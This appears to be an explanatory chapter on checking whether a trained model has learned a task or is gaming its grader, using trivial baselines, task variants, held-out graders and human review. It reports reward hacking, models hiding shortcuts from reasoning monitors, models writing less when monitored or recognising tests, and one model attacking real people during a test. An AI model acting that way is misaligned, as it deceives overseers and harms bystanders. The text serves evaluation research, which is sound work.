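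## Checking whether the task was learned

Randomized and varied teachers make many tricks less effective, but a builder still has to check whether a particular learner can do the task. Some checks take minutes and others take weeks, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

### What a program with no skill scores

The builder can do the easiest check without the learner, by submitting the work of a program that cannot do the task, such as one that does nothing or gives the same answer to every question. A learner can get the same score as this program without any skill.

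Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench, the benchmark of customer-service conversations, with an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes the agent if the database stays unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks without knowing the rules. The empty-response agent also passed 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that printed the entire database would pass another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because on those tasks the grader only searches the reply for a piece of text.

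Such a high floor also distorts the scores above it. Suppose an agent can pass 38 of 100 tasks by changing nothing. If it does so and completes half of the other 62, it scores 69% (38 + 31), although it failed half the tasks that required action. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately is better than subtracting the floor, because a good agent has to leave the database alone when the rules require it and should get credit for doing so.

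LLM judges can have the same flaw. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the judge accepted an empty reply when the stored answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in the tasks or their setup and seven had flaws in the grading. Their checklist for developers includes publishing a trivial agent's score alongside the other results.

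*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from its own benchmark. An agent had to download trade records page by page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a script that used no language model got 96.8.

There were two reasons for this. The *scaffold*, the fixed program that connects a model to its tools, did the retrying, cleaning and submitting itself. The grader checked the form of the submission and the agent's report about it, but never compared the records with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648, and a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

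With the old scaffold, seven models tied under the old grader and still tied under a new one that checked the records. When Zhang and colleagues also had the models do the work instead of the scaffold, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. A builder should therefore test the system both without the model and with a trivial model in its place.

The choice of trivial learner affects whether the check reveals a shortcut. In the food experiment, a network that never ate would have been right only half the time, which would not have revealed a problem. But a network that received the rewards without seeing the items could have scored almost perfectly by alternating. The most revealing baseline therefore hides only the content of the task and keeps the order, the feedback and the answer options. For a multiple-choice test, this means showing the options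 without the question.

### New versions of the same tasks

The next check is to change details that should not matter, such as names, numbers and wording, while keeping the required skill the same. Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, and Pyatkin and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar constraints. In both cases, what the models had learned in training did not fully carry over to the changed versions.

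A new version can also be harder than the original, so the builder has to test the starting model on both. Suppose there are 500 problems, each in two versions:

| Model | Original version | New version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 43% | 2 points |
| After training | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The new versions seem to be slightly harder for everyone, which leaves 8 points that appeared during training. To see whether chance could explain this, the builder counts the problems that a model solves in only one version. If the trained model solves 75 only in the original version and 25 only in the new one, the standard error of its drop is

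√(75 + 25 − (75 − 25)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 1.9 points

If the starting model also solves 100 problems in one version but not the other, the standard error of the 8 points is about 2.8, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would have given the trained model's drop a standard error of 2.7 points instead of 1.9.

New versions of a task reveal memorized answers, but not a flaw in the grader if the same grader scores them. For example, in an experiment by Moya and colleagues, each task gave a model six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 112212 becomes 12 12 21 21 12 21. The imperfect grader checked only the last pair, while the reference score required all six to be right. The researchers kept 208 of the 1,024 combinations of rule and input for testing.

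A learner that worked out only the last pair and filled in the rest at random would earn full marks from the imperfect grader on all 208 new tasks, but would get the complete answer right about once in 1,024 attempts. The test rules also appeared in training with other inputs, so even full success would not show that a model could apply an unfamiliar rule.

A program that generates tasks from a random number, called a seed, can easily produce new versions. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark this way, and the true records for each seed are known exactly, but they caution that a learner may still have seen the templates before. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of agents that worked out a generator's structure or overfitted to seeds a judge had reused. The builder therefore needs fresh seeds for the final test, and some tasks from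 a different generator.

When a builder already suspects a particular shortcut, the best version to test is the same task with the shortcut removed. Shao and colleagues measure the effect as

gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

Researchers examined 2,385 records of runs on 15 agent benchmarks. In one task, an agent had to discover an efficient network for sorting numbers. It submitted a published design known to be optimal and received full marks, though the record showed no search by the agent. Where a comparison was possible, the gaps ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had already found a shortcut in each of these cases, so the figures do not show how inflated a typical score is. If an agent could have used a shortcut but didn't, the gap would be zero.

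### A second teacher at several checkpoints

Since new tasks alone cannot expose errors in grading, the next check uses a held-out teacher. The builder saves copies of the learner during training and has both teachers score each copy. Suppose they do this on 400 tasks:

| Checkpoint | Training teacher | Held-out teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| End | 92% | 78% | 14 points |

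If the two teachers score independent samples of answers, the standard error of the final gap is

√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 400) ≈ 2.5 points

The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But a large gap does not by itself show that the learner has exploited the training teacher, because the held-out teacher may be stricter. A stricter teacher gives lower scores throughout training, even at the start, before the learner can have learned the training teacher's quirks, so the 9-point growth in the gap still needs an explanation.

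Growth in the gap is harder to measure than its size, because the estimate includes the errors of both the initial and final gaps. The initial gap has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the growth has a standard error of about 4.3 points and a 95% interval of about 1 to 17 points. The estimate is more precise if both teachers grade the same answers. Suppose 28 answers at the start pass only with the training teacher and 8 only with the held-out one, and at the end the numbers are 60 and 4. The standard error of the growth then falls to about 2.4 points, and the interval narrows to 4 to 14 points. Both teachers can grade the same written answers, but simulated users require separate conversations with the learner, so the builder needs more of them.

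Even a growing gap between the two teachers' scores can arise without the learner exploiting its teacher. If the held-out teacher rejects a tenth of the right answers and the two otherwise agree, the gap is 5 points when half the answers are right and 9.2 points when 92% are. This strictness would account for 9.2 of the final 14 points, and the remaining 4.8 could still be chance with only 400 tasks.

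A reference score that falls while the training score rises is stronger evidence that the learner is exploiting its teacher. If the learner were improving at the task, a reference teacher of constant strictness would give it more credit, not less. This pattern appeared in the science runs of *Rubric Dropout* and in the medical run with the weak judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The latter study also uses an exploitation rate, which is a closer check on newly credited criteria, and a self-internalization gap, which can be measured without a second teacher.

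The builder should also check any fall from the highest score, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. At a true success rate of 78% on 400 tasks, a score has a standard error of about 2 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still typically score almost 4 points above the average. The builder should compare the peak and final checkpoints again on new tasks, and report the final result on tasks not used to choose the checkpoint.

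Score ceilings can hide whether a learner is exploiting its teacher. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes experiments in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained with deliberately degraded graders while an exact grader scored every answer. When the training grader checked only the outcome, its reward stopped rising within a few steps. After that, the gap between the two graders' scores can change only if the exact grader's score does. A held-out teacher whose scores also reach a ceiling is even less useful. If the tasks are so easy that both teachers pass nearly every answer, their scores show no gap, even if the learner would use a trick on harder tasks. The test should therefore include tasks that the learner seldom solved before training.

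The reference can also be wrong. In the same experiments, a set of rules with one rule missing gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible cases. Zhu and colleagues report that a check of 500 tasks in BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, found that 11.65% of the stored answers were wrong. Once they allowed for such errors, the top-ranked system's true rank could have been anywhere from first to thirteenth.

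Different flaws in a reference mislead the builder in different ways. If the reference has the same bias as the training teacher, the scores from both rise together and the builder sees no gap. If it rejects a notation that the learner has started to use, its score can fall while the learner improves. If a tenth of an answer key is wrong, a learner that is always right scores 90%, so a score of 97% means the learner has reproduced some of the key's mistakes.

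For code, the held-out teacher can be a second set of tests. *SpecBench* (2026) shows coding agents one set of tests, hides another, and measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. For a database program, the visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden ones check how features work together. An agent that tailors its program to the visible tests will fail many hidden ones, but an agent that made an honest effort may also fail many if it overlooked how two features interact. Growth in the gap during training would again be more informative than a single measurement.

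A learner's reference score may rise even if it learned nothing from the teacher's verdicts. Training a second copy with random rewards can test for this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that such a run takes the same course whichever answer checker researchers use to record its progress, provided the checker does not affect the training, for example by choosing the problems. Any improvement in that run must therefore come from something other than the verdicts. If accuracy rises by 30 points with real rewards and by 6 with random ones, the real rewards probably account for about 24 points. This control requires an additional training run, so it makes sense mainly when the source of an improvement matters.

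### Having people read the answers

People are the most expensive graders, but they don't have to read everything. In the example with 400 tasks, both teachers accept 308 of the final answers and reject 28. The training teacher alone accepts 60, and the held-out teacher alone accepts 4. Suppose people read all the answers except those that both teachers accepted, and a random 30 of those:

| Verdicts | Answers | Read by people | Judged right |
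|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 308 | 30 | 27 |
| Only the training teacher accepts | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Only the held-out teacher accepts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both reject | 28 | 28 | 0 |

The estimated number of right answers is 308 × 27 ÷ 30 + 15 + 4, or about 296. The learner's true success rate is then about 74%, with a standard error of about 4 points, and people have read 122 answers instead of 400. If they had read only the disputed answers and trusted the teachers wherever they agreed, the estimate would have been 82%, because errors that both teachers share can be found only by reading some of the agreed answers.

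A convincing wrong answer can mislead human readers as well as automated teachers. Letting the readers run the code or look up the facts helps, as does hiding from them which checkpoint an answer came from and what the teachers decided.

When the task is conversation, people have to play the customer themselves, not just read what the learner said. In the comparison of two simulated restaurant customers, the large gap measured with one simulator mostly disappeared when people played the customer. A builder who can arrange only a few conversations with people should use them to test the learner that will go into use, after easier checks have ruled out the others.

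### Learners that recognize a test

All these checks assume that the learner behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. That assumption is less safe for recent language models, which often reason about whether they are being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help monitors catch misbehavior are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected, in *Evidence &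 Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings.

The 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it behaved differently. The model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is being tested, and neither the thought nor the conclusion has to change what it does. In the Anthropic audits of the same model that cheema discusses, awareness of a test shaped a choice in fewer than half of the transcripts. Showing that the model can tell tests from ordinary use would also require knowing how often it has the same thought in ordinary use.

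Builders should be careful about excusing bad behavior on the grounds that the model thought the situation was not real. During one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and recommend counting such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

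A model's written reasoning can reveal a shortcut that its answer does not. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), suggests that punishing a model for discussing shortcuts can hide them without preventing them. Google analyzed an existing training run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. Over the run, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

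Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. If these signs reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A builder who counted only the mentions would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where training did not act on the reasoning, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

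These findings do not make trivial learners less useful, because they are used to measure the teacher and do not suspect that they are being tested. New versions of tasks still test ability, since a learner does not gain a skill by suspecting a test. But they are less reliable for measuring how often a learner takes shortcuts, because it may solve both the original and the new version without shortcuts if both look like tests.

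A held-out teacher is most informative when it grades answers saved from ordinary training. The learner wrote those answers for the training teacher, so they show how it behaves when that teacher's score counts. In a separate test session, a learner that recognizes the test may avoid shortcuts it takes in training, which would make the gap between the two teachers' scores look too small. For the same reason, people should review samples from ordinary use, where users have agreed to this, as well as test sessions.

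Researchers have also tried to test directly whether a learner aims to please its grader. One method, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, is to train copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning on invented documents, and then measure whose preferences each copy follows. The documents describe what the grader prefers and what someone else, such as the users, prefers. If later copies increasingly follow the grader's preferences, training has probably taught the model to seek the grader's approval. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find this effect. The result applies to one model, and a learner can also exploit a grader's quirks by habit, without any idea of what the grader prefers.

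Written reasoning has become a weaker check on whether a learner has learned the task. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the builder has good reason to investigate, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the learner isn't using one. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. A builder should therefore not base rewards on written reasoning, and should look for shortcuts mainly in what the learner submits and does.
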